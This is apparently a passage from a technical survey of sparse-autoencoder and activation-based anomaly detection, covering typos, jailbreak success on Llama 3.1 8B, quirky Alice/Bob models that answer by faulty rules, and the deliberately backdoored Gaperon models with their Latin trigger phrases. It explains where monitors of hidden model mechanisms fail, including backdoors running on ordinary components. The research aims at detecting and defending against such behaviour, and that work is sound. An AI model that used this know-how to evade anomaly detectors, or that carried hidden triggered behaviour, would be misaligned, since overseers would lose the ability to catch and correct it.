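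Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, intervened on code models to answer a different question, which was what components make a model write Python rather than Rust, C# or PHP. In their main test, they patched selected components from a run in one of the other languages into a Python run. They first limited the search to the 12 most promising components. It found a group that moved the model towards the other language and beat random groups of the same size in only 1 of 15 combinations of model and language. With 40 components, it found such a group in 6 of 15.

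The measured gap between languages also depended on the prompts. It was about 1.6 on prompts built to force a choice of language and about 0.01 on naturally occurring programs. If a search finds no separate components for a programming language, the search may therefore have been too small or the prompts unsuitable. Even finding such components would not show whether the model solves a problem in code through the same steps as in prose.

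Some evidence suggests that sharing extends beyond text. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that models represent inputs with similar meanings close together in a common space, including sentences in different languages, images and sounds. Interventions in that space, such as using English to steer a model on a non-English input, have the expected effects. Like other successful edits, these interventions do not show that different kinds of input normally reach the output through the same computation.

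### When a new language needs other components

Whether a model uses the same mechanism for two languages depends on what it has to do in them. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) studied how models choose the right verb form in 29 languages. Spanish changes the verb with the subject ("hablo", "hablas", "habla"), Swedish uses "talar" for every subject, and English adds an "-s" only for "he", "she" or "it". Each prompt gave a verb and a pronoun, and the model had to complete the verb.

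For pairs of prompts that differed in the pronoun, the researchers patched attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, one at a time from the first run into the second. This gave them a map of which heads mattered for each language. Across five model families, the maps of languages that change the verb resembled each other far more than they resembled the maps of languages that don't. The most important heads put about 29% of their attention on the pronoun in languages that change the verb and 18% in the others.

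English fell in between. It was closer to languages like Spanish when the verb needed an "-s", as in "she speaks", than when it did not, as in "I speak", though most detectors would rate both sentences as equally familiar.

Suppose the trusted set is entirely in Chinese, whose verbs don't change form, and a harmless Spanish sentence arrives. To choose the verb ending, the model may use attention heads that did little for verbs in the trusted set, so even a perfect detector of new mechanisms might flag the sentence. Familiar mechanisms don't show that an input is harmless either, because ordinary language components can carry out a backdoor, as they do in the deliberately backdoored Gaperon models.

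Models can also process languages differently before any grammar is involved. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models often received Arabic words in small fragments and used layers up to the third to reassemble them. Components can also be partly shared between languages. Martins and Dunn cite work by Tang and colleagues on neurons that respond mainly to particular languages. About 25% of the neurons active on a Japanese task were also active on Chinese ones, and switching off the neurons for one language affected performance in the other.

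The evidence for sharing also comes mostly from languages that the models handle well. Gidi and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly and dropped any combination of model and language with fewer than 50 usable prompts, which reduced their original 34 languages to 29. In their translation tests, Brinkmann and colleagues likewise used only sentences on which Llama 3 made correct grammatical predictions. A language as rare in web data as Welsh could produce a high rarity score, and the model could also be less reliable in it, so the assumption of shared steps would need to be tested separately for such languages.

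## Typos, jailbreaks and shifted data: what feature-based scores detect

A language that a model handles poorly is one example of *distribution shift*, a difference between a network's training data and the data it receives in use. Inputs from the new data are *out of distribution*. Two 2026 papers use SAEs to detect such inputs, one mainly in text and the other in images. Both report scores that often separate shifted inputs from ordinary ones, but it is less clear whether the network also processes shifted inputs by a different mechanism.

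### Counting the features that typos add

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh and colleagues start with a model that has probably never seen a typo. They train a small, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The model reads one character at a time, so a misspelled word takes up as many positions as the correct one. To make a typo, they swap two neighbouring letters, replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or change the capitalisation. They put at most one typo in each word and vary the share of words affected.

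They then count the distinct features active anywhere in the text, with and without typos. The count rises almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. When every word has a typo, layer 6 has nearly 30% more active features than on the clean text. A TopK SAE would hide this effect because it fixes the number of active features, so the researchers use only SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty.

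Suresh and colleagues call the extra features "fallacious" in their conference abstract and "spurious" in the full paper. Typos don't change what a story means, so the researchers treat any features that the clean text doesn't activate as surplus. The count doesn't depend on what individual features represent, so it would include a feature that responds to misspelled words, even though that would be an accurate response to the input.

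The researchers repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE with 65,536 features at layer 19 of 32. They added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. With typos in 5% of words, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. Accuracy also fell for two OpenAI models, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The researchers could not inspect the internals of the OpenAI models, but in Llama the number of active features rose along with the errors.

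On a version of the exam designed to exclude questions that models may have memorised, Llama's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3% when 75% of words had typos, and the feature count rose by up to 10.2%. This 7.4-point drop in accuracy is about half the drop that typos in 5% of words caused on the original exam, so some of the original drop may come from disrupted recall of memorised questions. Llama reads tokens instead of single characters, so a typo can split one token into several. Each additional token gives more features a chance to fire, which could explain part of the rise in feature count in Llama, though not in the small GPT-2.

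The researchers turned these measurements into a detector with the "energy score" from the worked example, which adds the reconstruction error to a sum that gives rare features more weight. On the small GPT-2, the energy score separated clean stories from stories with typos in 20% of words with an AUROC of 0.815. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.762, and a score based on entropy (the model's uncertainty about the next character) reached 0.573. With typos in 80% of words, the energy score reached 0.999, and the Mahalanobis distance was nearly as high at 0.982.

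### Jailbreaks that work and jailbreaks that fail

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 9,938 jailbreak prompts from a public dataset and had another model grade the responses. Llama complied with 46% of them. The researchers then compared the features active on the last token of each prompt, just before Llama began its answer.

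Successful jailbreaks activated more features overall than unsuccessful ones. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active in a successful jailbreak and 5.3 in an unsuccessful one. Some of that gap comes from how the features were selected, because a feature correlated with success is by definition more active when jailbreaks succeed. A classifier that used only the count of additional features was right about 67.8% of prompts.

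All of these prompts were jailbreaks, so the comparison doesn't test whether the count can distinguish an attack from a harmless request. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the extra features distract the model from refusing, but the comparison doesn't establish that direction of cause. By layer 19 the model may already have begun to prepare a compliant answer, so some of the features could result from its failure to refuse. Several of the jailbreaks quoted in the paper also dictate the opening words of the reply, and the model may represent that instruction on the last token.

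The researchers next tried to make Llama's features on successful jailbreaks resemble those on unsuccessful ones. They used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to it while keeping its original weights fixed. Training reduced the mean squared difference between $z$, the vector of features on the last token of a successful jailbreak, and $\mu$, the average of these vectors over unsuccessful ones. They placed the additions only in the attention blocks before layer 19.

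On 1,988 new prompts, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 46% to 7%, while accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.09%. The model refused 3.0% of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, down from 3.5%, so it had not simply learned to refuse more often.

The same method gave a less clear result on question answering. The shifted inputs were speech-recognition transcripts of passages, which contained transcription errors, and the targets came from the original written passages. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the transcripts, but also from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean text. The gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 percentage points, so most of the gain came from general improvement at the task rather than better handling of transcription errors.

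### Comparing an image with its predicted class

Karmacharya and colleagues detect unfamiliar images with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, so their score depends on which features are active and in what proportions. They trained SAEs with 2,048 features on four layers of a vision transformer, keeping 128 features active in the two earlier layers and 384 in the two later ones. Their SAEs for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, have 1,024 features, of which 64 or 96 are active.

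Both networks sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard dataset. The researchers first average the features of each class's training images at each layer. When a new image arrives, they take the class that the network predicts, $\hat{c}$, and calculate

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat{c},l}}{\|z_l\|\,\|\mu_{\hat{c},l}\|}$$

where $L$ is the set of layers, $z_l$ is the image's feature vector at layer $l$ and $\mu_{\hat{c},l}$ is the average for the predicted class. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For example, if a class average is $(2, 2, 0)$, an image with features $(1, 1, 0)$ has a similarity of 1, while one with features $(1, 0, 1)$ has a similarity of 0.5. The detector flags images whose average falls below a threshold.

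The tests for unfamiliar content used eight datasets, including pictures of other plants and animals, textures, handwritten digits, clothing and medical images. Three other datasets contained ImageNet classes with a changed appearance, such as blurred or noisy photographs. The seven baselines included two versions of the Mahalanobis distance, a nearest-neighbour method and two scores based on the classifier's outputs.

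The SAE method had the best average AUROC on both networks, for images with a changed appearance as well as for unfamiliar content. The transformer's average on unfamiliar content was 0.924, but its AUROC varied widely between datasets. It was 0.986 for handwritten digits but only 0.726 for SSB-Hard, a deliberately difficult set of new classes. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the detector would also accept 84% of SSB-Hard images.

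TopK can also change which features are active for reasons that have little to do with the content. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies this in language models. Rephrasing a sentence can make an active feature fall below the cutoff because other features now score higher, even if its own score has hardly changed.

Unlike the energy score, the cosine score depends on the network's answer. Suppose someone plants a backdoor that makes the network label any photograph with a yellow sticker as a bus. A photograph of a dog with a sticker would probably still activate dog features in the earlier layers. Those features would differ greatly from the average for buses, so the detector might flag the image. But a dog in fog that the network mistakes for a bus could produce the same mismatch. A real bus with a sticker might produce no mismatch, even if the sticker alone determined the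 label.

### Semantic shift and covariate shift

Karmacharya and colleagues distinguish two causes of distribution shift. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, *covariate shift* is a change in which images are likely to occur, $p(x)$, and *semantic shift* is a change in which labels belong to a given image, $p(y|x)$. In their experiments, a blurred photograph of a familiar class is an example of covariate shift, and a handwritten digit shown to a network trained only on ImageNet classes is one of semantic shift.

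Neither definition refers to the network, so we can't infer the network's mechanism from the type of shift. If someone replaced the classifier with one that relies on completely different features, the blurred photograph would still be a covariate shift and the digit a semantic one.

An okapi is not among the 1,000 classes, so an image of one is a semantic shift. A network might wrongly call it a zebra because of its striped legs, but the mechanism could be entirely normal, using the same features and connections by which the network recognises real zebras. A husky belongs to a familiar class, but heavy snow would make the image a covariate shift. If the snow hides most of the dog, the network might still get the right answer from the sled behind it, which may be an unusual mechanism.

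The terms don't separate typos from jailbreaks either. If $y$ is the response the developers want, both are covariate shifts, because a typo in an exam question doesn't change the correct answer, and a harmful request still calls for a refusal when the user presents it as part of a story.

The layer where a shift appears is also weak evidence about mechanism. Karmacharya and colleagues found that blurred and other corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers, while drawings and other renditions of familiar objects stood out most in the last layer. They also had a vision-language model label the features and judge whether the labels fitted each image. The labels fitted ordinary images more often than shifted ones, especially in later layers. The researchers caution against interpreting this pattern causally, because a mismatch in a late layer may result from a difference that arose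 much earlier.

### Different inputs with similar scores

The energy score also responds to changes of style. Suresh and colleagues used the small GPT-2 to score four kinds of text:

| Text | Mean energy score |
|---|---|
| TinyStories without typos | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| TinyStories with typos in 50% of words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

Shakespeare's text gets a higher anomaly score than stories in which half the words have typos. A model trained only on simple stories may well misinterpret Shakespeare, but it might also apply its usual steps to unusual words, and the score is high in either case.

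An unfamiliar topic can have a similar effect, which some detectors exploit. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a system for recognising text outside a chosen subject area. The system averages each feature's activation over the tokens of a text, discards features that are common everywhere, and keeps the strongest of the rest at each layer. Such a system can help keep a chatbot on its subject, whatever mechanism the model uses to answer.

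Disordered text raises the feature count even when all its words are familiar. In the earlier study *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of ordinary texts and gave them to Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters. Shuffling single words activated an average of 81 more features in layer 9 than the original text did. The increase was smaller when they kept longer runs of words together.

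Changing only what surrounds a request can also have a large effect on SAE features. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) compared adding irrelevant context or formatting around 1,000 prompts with making small edits to punctuation and wording. In all 27 SAEs tested, which came from eight language models, the added context and formatting changed the features more than the small edits.

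Jailbreaks often wrap a request in a long story or role-play. A high count could come mostly from the wrapping rather than from whatever defeats the refusal. One could test this by putting harmless requests in the same wrappers and seeing whether the count rises just as much.

Mei and Ma also measured how these changes affected two classifiers that use SAE features to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The average size of the largest recurring feature changes correlated only weakly with how far those changes pushed a classifier towards the wrong answer. The effect also depended on the direction of each change, the weight the classifier gave the feature, and how close the original decision was, none of which can be determined from a count of active features.

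### The case for a real change in processing

Suresh and colleagues have good reasons to think that their score measures something about the model, not just about one particular SAE. When they retrained the SAE from different random starting weights, they got nearly the same results. Scores from different layers of the small GPT-2 also largely agreed on which texts were out of distribution.

The score also helped predict which texts would be most useful for fine-tuning. After the small GPT-2 was fine-tuned on misspelled stories with high energy scores, its loss on new misspelled text was more than 3% lower than after the same amount of training on low-scoring stories. This suggests the score tracks something the model has not yet learned, although the gains for Llama were minimal.

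Separate evidence suggests that typos trigger additional computation inside language models. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) identified neurons and attention heads that are especially active on typos and help the model recover the intended word. Neurons in the middle layers are central to this repair when it depends on the wider context. The same neurons and heads also help the model understand ordinary text, so the repair is partly a heavier use of an existing mechanism. If the extra SAE features are part of this repair, they are useful and should not be called "fallacious".

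The fine-tuning on jailbreaks is the strongest evidence that the features matter, since moving them towards a reference pattern changed Llama's behaviour. However, the training target was the average state in which Llama refuses. Training could have reached it by strengthening features that promote refusal, even if the extra features had not caused the compliance. Training also changed the model's weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about the original Llama.

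A more direct test would leave the weights alone. Take a question that the model answers correctly when clean and incorrectly with typos, and find the features that are active only in the misspelled version. Set those features to zero while the model reads the misspelled question, and keep the rest of the activation, including the reconstruction error, as it was. There are three main outcomes:

- If the correct answer returns, the extra features were contributing to the error.
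- If the model becomes less accurate across many such questions, the features were probably helping it to repair the typos.
- If nothing changes, the features may be by-products, or another pathway may do the same job.

For comparison, the experimenter should also remove the same number of random features of similar strength, since any large disturbance can change an answer. Adding the extra features to the clean question would test whether they are enough to cause the error.

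*From Noise to Narrative* reports a similar experiment, in which Gemma 2B-IT, a small Google model, summarised 1,006 articles and another model scored each summary from 0 to 1 for invented content. The researchers found the ten features in the articles that best predicted a high score and set them to zero while Gemma read the text. The mean score among the worst quarter of the summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

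This is better causal evidence than a count, because the researchers intervened on the features and the summaries changed. But they reported the drop for summaries chosen for their high scores, and such scores would tend to fall after almost any disturbance. Removing ten random features would show how much of the drop depends on which features are removed. The articles were also ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show that the features added by typos cause mistakes.

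Mei and Ma come closer to the proposed test in another respect, by restoring features to their values before the prompt changed. Restoring about 20 features reversed roughly 72% of the errors the changes caused in each of their two safety classifiers. But they corrected the features only inside the classifiers, so the language model's own computation stayed the same.

The corresponding test for jailbreaks is to zero the extra features on the last token of a successful prompt, without fine-tuning. If Llama then refused, but still answered harmless requests in the same role-play, that would be good evidence that those features helped the jailbreak succeed. Calling the mechanism anomalous would also require showing that the features don't play the same part in Llama's answers to trusted prompts.

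## Quirky language models: counting features never seen in trusted data

With typos and jailbreaks, nobody knows in advance which inputs a model processes in an unusual way. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to answer the same questions in two ways and choosing which prompts trigger each one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* introduced such models in 2023. Johnston and colleagues later used them to test many detectors, including one that counts SAE features that never appeared in trusted data.

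### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. Each prompt names a character. If the name is Alice, the model learns to answer correctly, and if it is Bob, the model learns to answer by a faulty rule. Six of the datasets matter most here:

| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule | Harder questions have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Accept it only if the first digit is one too high | Larger numbers |
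| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 inhabitants? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries | Smaller cities |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is east of Greenwich | Smaller cities |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains any of 2,000 positive words | Higher error from other language models |
| NLI (natural language inference) | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Check the second sentence for words such as "not" or "never" | Higher error from other language models |
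| SciQ | Is this the answer to a science question? | Yes if the accompanying passage contains it | Higher error from other language models |

Bob is sometimes right. Alice says "12 + 14 = 26" is true and "12 + 14 = 36" is false, while Bob says the opposite. Both say "12 + 14 = 27" is false, so the model is right under either name, but under Bob's it is right for a bad reason. Under Christiano's definition, a detector should flag that case too.

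The model apparently still represents the correct answer when it follows the faulty rule. Mallen and colleagues trained classifiers to read the correct answer from the last layer's activations, and these did almost as well under Bob (an average AUROC of 0.862 on hard questions) as under Alice (0.867).

Their anomaly detector used only Alice questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. They trained a probe at every layer to predict the answer. The probes' outputs formed a short vector for each question, and the anomaly score was that vector's Mahalanobis distance from the average vector. They tested whether the score could distinguish hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95, and detection was nearly perfect on almost every dataset where the models had clearly learned to treat the two characters differently.

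### Varying the names

Every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score just by noticing the name. (A later test by Keenan and colleagues, who perturb the model's weights, also uses these two characters.)

Johnston and colleagues replaced Alice and Bob with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. Their trusted set contains easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contains hard questions with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. No name in the test set appears in the trusted set, so an unfamiliar name no longer marks an anomaly.

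The researchers compared the two designs using the Mahalanobis distance on activations from Mistral 7B, a language model of similar size to Llama 3.1 8B. The extra names improved detection only on modular addition, and often made it much worse on the other datasets. EleutherAI, the research group behind both papers, had some reason to expect the 2023 method to still work, because a good probe for the answer should ignore the name in the prompt. But that method also did significantly worse, so some of its original success probably depended on the names.

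Varying the names does not fully remove the shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned the models on all 32 names, so the models had to learn which names belong together. If a model represents "Bob-like" as a direction in its activations, a detector can react to that direction. Sorting the names is arguably the first step of the different mechanism, but it does not show that the model then applies Bob's rule.

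### The count on Llama 3.1 8B

Johnston and colleagues tested SAEs only on Llama 3.1 8B. According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, these were TopK SAEs applied to layers 23 and 29. They were trained on the original Llama, before any quirky fine-tuning, so they may well lack a feature for a distinction that fine-tuning created, such as that between Alice-like and Bob-like names.

The count of unseen features had a mean AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, which uses no SAE. Applying the distance that treats features as independent to the same SAE features gave 0.729. The raw-activation detector used more layers, so the comparison is not exactly equivalent, but the results show no sign that the SAE helped.

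The averages combine near-perfect results with results at chance:

| Dataset | Llama learned the quirk | Unseen-feature count | Mahalanobis distance on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | Yes | 0.986 | 0.964 |
| Population | Yes | 0.481 | 0.491 |
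| Sentiment | Yes | 0.454 | 0.541 |
| Hemisphere | No | 0.501 | 0.517 |
| NLI | No | 0.496 | 0.532 |
| SciQ | No | 0.455 | 0.365 |

To decide whether a model had learned a quirk, EleutherAI tested the model's predictions under each character's name. It measured how much better they fit that character's answers than the other character's. The smaller of the two differences is the model's quirkiness coefficient. Llama's coefficient was below zero on Hemisphere, NLI and SciQ, so at least one character did not behave as intended.

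Llama had no Bob-like behaviour on Hemisphere for a detector to find, so the score of 0.501 there is not a miss. If anything, the score is mildly reassuring, because half of the test used Bob-like names and the names alone did not raise the count.

Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded combinations in which the model had not learned the quirk, but their published averages, 0.737 and 0.741, include all ten rows. Without the last three rows, the count averages 0.846 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.857. Both detectors look better this way, but the SAE still adds nothing.

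On Population and Sentiment, by contrast, Llama did learn to answer differently. It was less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic datasets and leaned towards the correct answer even under Bob, but EleutherAI still judged it "unambiguously quirky" on the datasets where detection was hard. The group concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave further work on them a lower priority.

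Sentiment is the clearer miss of the two, because Population's labels are flawed. Bob's rule for reviews may explain the miss. Alice has to weigh the whole sentence to judge "I wanted to love this kettle, but it leaks", while Bob only has to find "love". Features for positive words must be common in the trusted reviews, so Bob's faulty rule could rely entirely on familiar features.

The activations did contain some information about which character was answering, since a detector called quantum entropy reached 0.789 on the same Llama model. Besides the trusted data, this detector receives a batch of unlabeled, untrusted inputs and looks for directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted data. If many Bob prompts shift the activations the same way, it can detect a pattern that would be too weak to notice in a single prompt. This helps if someone can collect suspicious inputs and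 review them later, but not if the detector has to stop the first one.

### What the near-perfect scores detect

The arithmetic results may not show that the detectors responded to Bob's strange way of adding. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the datasets on which Mistral failed to learn the quirk, yet a detector based on Mistral's activations separated Bob-like from Alice-like prompts with an AUROC of 0.999. This detector used the local outlier factor, which flags an input if the trusted data are sparser around it than around its nearest neighbours.

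The score was nearly perfect although Mistral's answers hardly depended on the character. The model may have sorted the names into two groups, or even begun to compute Bob's answer, with little effect on its answers. This shows that a high AUROC on a quirky dataset does not require much quirky behaviour. It isn't a direct test of the feature count, because there were no SAEs for Mistral.

Johnston and colleagues also calculated separate results for questions on which the two characters agree and those on which they disagree. For Llama, the count averaged 0.747 when they agree and 0.715 when they disagree. A detector of wrong answers should do much worse when Bob is right, but the count did not. A detector of mechanisms should work on both groups, because Bob uses his faulty rule on both, but a detector that recognises Bob-like names would give the same result.

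The best predictor of success was how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie in the model's activations. EleutherAI measured this as

$$S = \frac{\|\mu_{Alice} - \mu_{Bob}\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the average activations under the two kinds of name, and the denominator is the total variance of the activations. In the experiments by Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's values of $S$ were lower than Mistral's, which fits the poorer results on Llama.

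This separation was only weakly related to the corresponding separation in the model's outputs, with an $R^2$ of 0.09. In other words, two groups of prompts can lie far apart inside the network without the model answering them very differently, and the reverse. The detectors mostly followed the internal distance. (Nobody could use $S$ to predict whether a detector will work on a new model, since calculating it requires labelled examples of the anomaly.)

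### What the correlations between detectors show

Johnston and colleagues found that datasets that were easy for one detector were usually easy for the others. Across datasets, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on activations correlates with that of the unseen-feature count at $r = 0.99$, with that of the local outlier factor on activations at 0.97, and with that of an attribution-based detector at 0.60.

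These correlations compare the detectors' AUROCs on each dataset at each layer, so they measure whether the detectors succeed in the same settings, not whether they flag the same inputs. For example, one detector could rank half of the Bob prompts above every Alice prompt and score the rest no differently from Alice prompts, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A second detector could do the same with the other half. If the two detectors caught equal shares of the Bob prompts on every dataset, and that share varied between datasets, the correlation would be 1 even if they never caught the same prompt.

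When both AUROCs are 1, as on most of the arithmetic datasets, both detectors score every Bob prompt as more anomalous than every Alice prompt. When both are near 0.5, the detectors' rankings of the prompts can be unrelated.

Llama's results also fall into two clusters, and a gap between clusters can produce a high correlation by itself. The correlation between the count and the Mahalanobis distance is again 0.99 across the ten rows of the table above, but about 0.5 across the five non-arithmetic rows. The second estimate is unreliable because it rests on five values so close to chance, but the drop shows that 0.99 mostly reflects the contrast between arithmetic and everything else.

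Still, the correlation is evidence that SAE features don't help detect anomalies that are hidden in raw activations. If they did, the feature count should have had a high AUROC on some datasets where the Mahalanobis distance had a low one, but there were no such datasets. EleutherAI got a similar result with a normalising flow, a network that converts activations into a simpler distribution without losing information. The Mahalanobis distance on its output had an average AUROC of 0.737, the same as the feature count.

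The lower correlation of 0.60 means that attribution succeeded and failed on somewhat different datasets and layers than activation-based detectors did. In some cases, activation-based detectors were at chance while attribution did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common. This suggests that attribution carries extra information, but a moderate correlation could also arise if the two detectors react to different irrelevant properties of the prompts.

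### Hard questions and lopsided answers

The test deliberately includes a second change, from easy questions to hard ones. In practice, people can verify the answers to easy questions and therefore trust them, but they most need a detector for questions they can't check.

EleutherAI saw this change in Mistral's activations on the Population dataset. At layer 16, the direction of greatest variation separated Bob prompts from Alice prompts, and the direction of second-greatest variation largely separated the easy trusted questions from the hard Alice questions. The second direction may simply track population, since difficulty in this dataset depends on the size of the city.

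A distance from the trusted average combines both differences. The AUROC doesn't show the effect of difficulty because it compares hard Bob questions only with hard Alice questions. Suppose easy Alice questions lie at a distance of about 10, hard Alice questions at 30 and hard Bob questions at 40. The AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 15, which would look generous on the trusted set, flags every hard question, whether Alice or Bob is answering. Mallen and colleagues anticipated this problem and used AUROC partly because it avoids choosing a threshold.

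In two datasets, Population and SciQ, the correct answer changed along with the difficulty. Every easy Population question concerns a city with more than 30,000 inhabitants and every hard one concerns a smaller place, so the correct answer is always yes in the trusted set and always no in the test set. For SciQ, the correct answer is yes for over 99% of the easy questions and no for over 99% of the hard ones. Mallen and colleagues left Population out of their detection results because its easy questions all have the same answer. Johnston and colleagues kept both datasets to see how such a shift affects detectors, though they describe it as extreme and unintended.

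The imbalance can reverse the result. On hard SciQ questions where the characters disagree, Alice almost always answers no and Bob almost always answers yes. Nearly all trusted answers are also yes, so Bob's answers look normal and Alice's look anomalous. One of EleutherAI's detectors for Mistral scored 0.079 on these questions, which means it ranked the normal prompt as more anomalous about 92% of the time. The detector used estimates of how ablations would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer, so it was probably sensitive to the answer.

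For Population, a small town in India would produce the same reversal, because Alice says no and Bob says yes. This may have contributed to Llama's scores just below 0.5, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations reached 1.000 with the same imbalance.

### Where attribution did better

For NLI, by contrast, Mistral learned the quirk, but detectors that read its activations mostly missed it. In EleutherAI's results, the Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.568 and the local outlier factor 0.513. EleutherAI also used attribution patching to estimate how much ablating each attention head would change the model's preference between the two possible answers. On these estimates, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.908 and the local outlier factor 0.925.

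Of all the quirky datasets, this one comes closest to a familiar input with a different mechanism. Alice has to compare two sentences, while Bob only has to look for a negation in one of them. Different attention heads would plausibly matter to the answer for each, even if the activations looked ordinary, but the AUROC alone does not show that the detector found this difference.

Adding the activations back in could eliminate the advantage. When EleutherAI joined the activations and attribution estimates into one vector, the Mahalanobis distance's detection performance fell to 0.468, probably because the thousands of activation entries outweighed the few attribution estimates. Averaging two separate anomaly scores instead gave 0.909.

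Attribution was not generally better than activations. On Sentiment with Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.687 on activations and 0.404 on attribution estimates. With Llama, however, the best attribution-based detector for Sentiment scored 0.741, compared with 0.541 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, a short summary of the Mistral experiments, reports that none of the team's attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

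EleutherAI also used a finer form of attribution to look for the place where Mistral switches between characters. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in the name and estimated how much each connection between two components contributed to the change in the answer:

$$\Delta S = (o_A - o'_A)^T \frac{\partial S}{\partial i_B}$$

Here $S$ is a score for the model's answer. The outputs of component $A$ on the two prompts are $o_A$ and $o'_A$, and the derivative measures how sensitive $S$ is to the input of a later component $B$. This method can't serve as an anomaly detector, because it needs known examples of both kinds of behaviour. But on several datasets, it identified the same important connection, from the second-to-last MLP block to the last one. The detectors that ablated only attention heads could not have found it.

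A switch so close to the output would fit one of EleutherAI's guesses, that the model computes both characters' answers for every prompt and selects one at the end. In that case, the same features might be active for both characters, and only their effects on the output would differ. Llama's SAEs are applied at layers 23 and 29, which both come before the switch if it happens as late in Llama as it seems to in Mistral. A count of unseen features at those layers could detect the name or the model's preparation for the switch, but not the switch itself.

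## A backdoor that works through the model's ordinary language components

Nobody has traced the complete path from a character's name to the answer in the quirky models, but researchers at the French research institute Inria have traced one backdoor from its trigger to the first word of the output. The backdoor makes a model switch from English to French, much as the word "kindly" does in the worked example. The model has to learn something new to recognise the trigger, but it seems to produce the French partly with components it also uses for ordinary French text.

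### Models with a harmless backdoor

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Later papers call the smallest one 1B. The training text is 54–65% English and 24–39% French, and most of the rest is code.

The researchers also mixed in 51,200 poisoned texts, split evenly between two triggers. Each text starts in ordinary English, contains a trigger of three Latin words, and then continues in French or German. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), which examines SAE features in the same models, gives the French trigger as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and the German one as "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". Each poisoned text appeared only once in a training run of 2 to 4 trillion tokens.

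On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger made the smallest model switch language 91.2% of the time, the 8B model 98.9% and the 24B model 99.3%. The German trigger worked almost as often, at 89.6%, 98.3% and 99.0%, although German probably makes up less than 1% of the training data.

This behaviour is convenient to study because it is easy to measure and because the same models also write French in the normal case, when the text so far is in French. Researchers can therefore compare two ways the models produce the same kind of output, as Christiano recommended.

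### Comparing the trigger with ordinary French text

A backdoor might have its own components or use the ones that normally set the output language. To find out which, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, took 1,000 English passages and split each into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation. Another language model translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They used activation patching to find the attention heads that matter for the trigger and those that matter for ordinary text.

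For the trigger, they compared two prompts with the same English context. One ended with the real trigger and the other with a fake one. They wrote ten fake triggers for each language, and each had the same number of tokens per word as the real one. They then copied the activation of one head $h$ from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger run and measured the effect on $y$, the first token of the French continuation:

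$$\Delta_h = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, head } h \text{ patched}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger})$$

If the patch doubles the probability of the French token, $\Delta_h$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The copied activation was the head's average over all the real-trigger prompts, so it mostly carried information that those prompts share and little about the content of any one passage.

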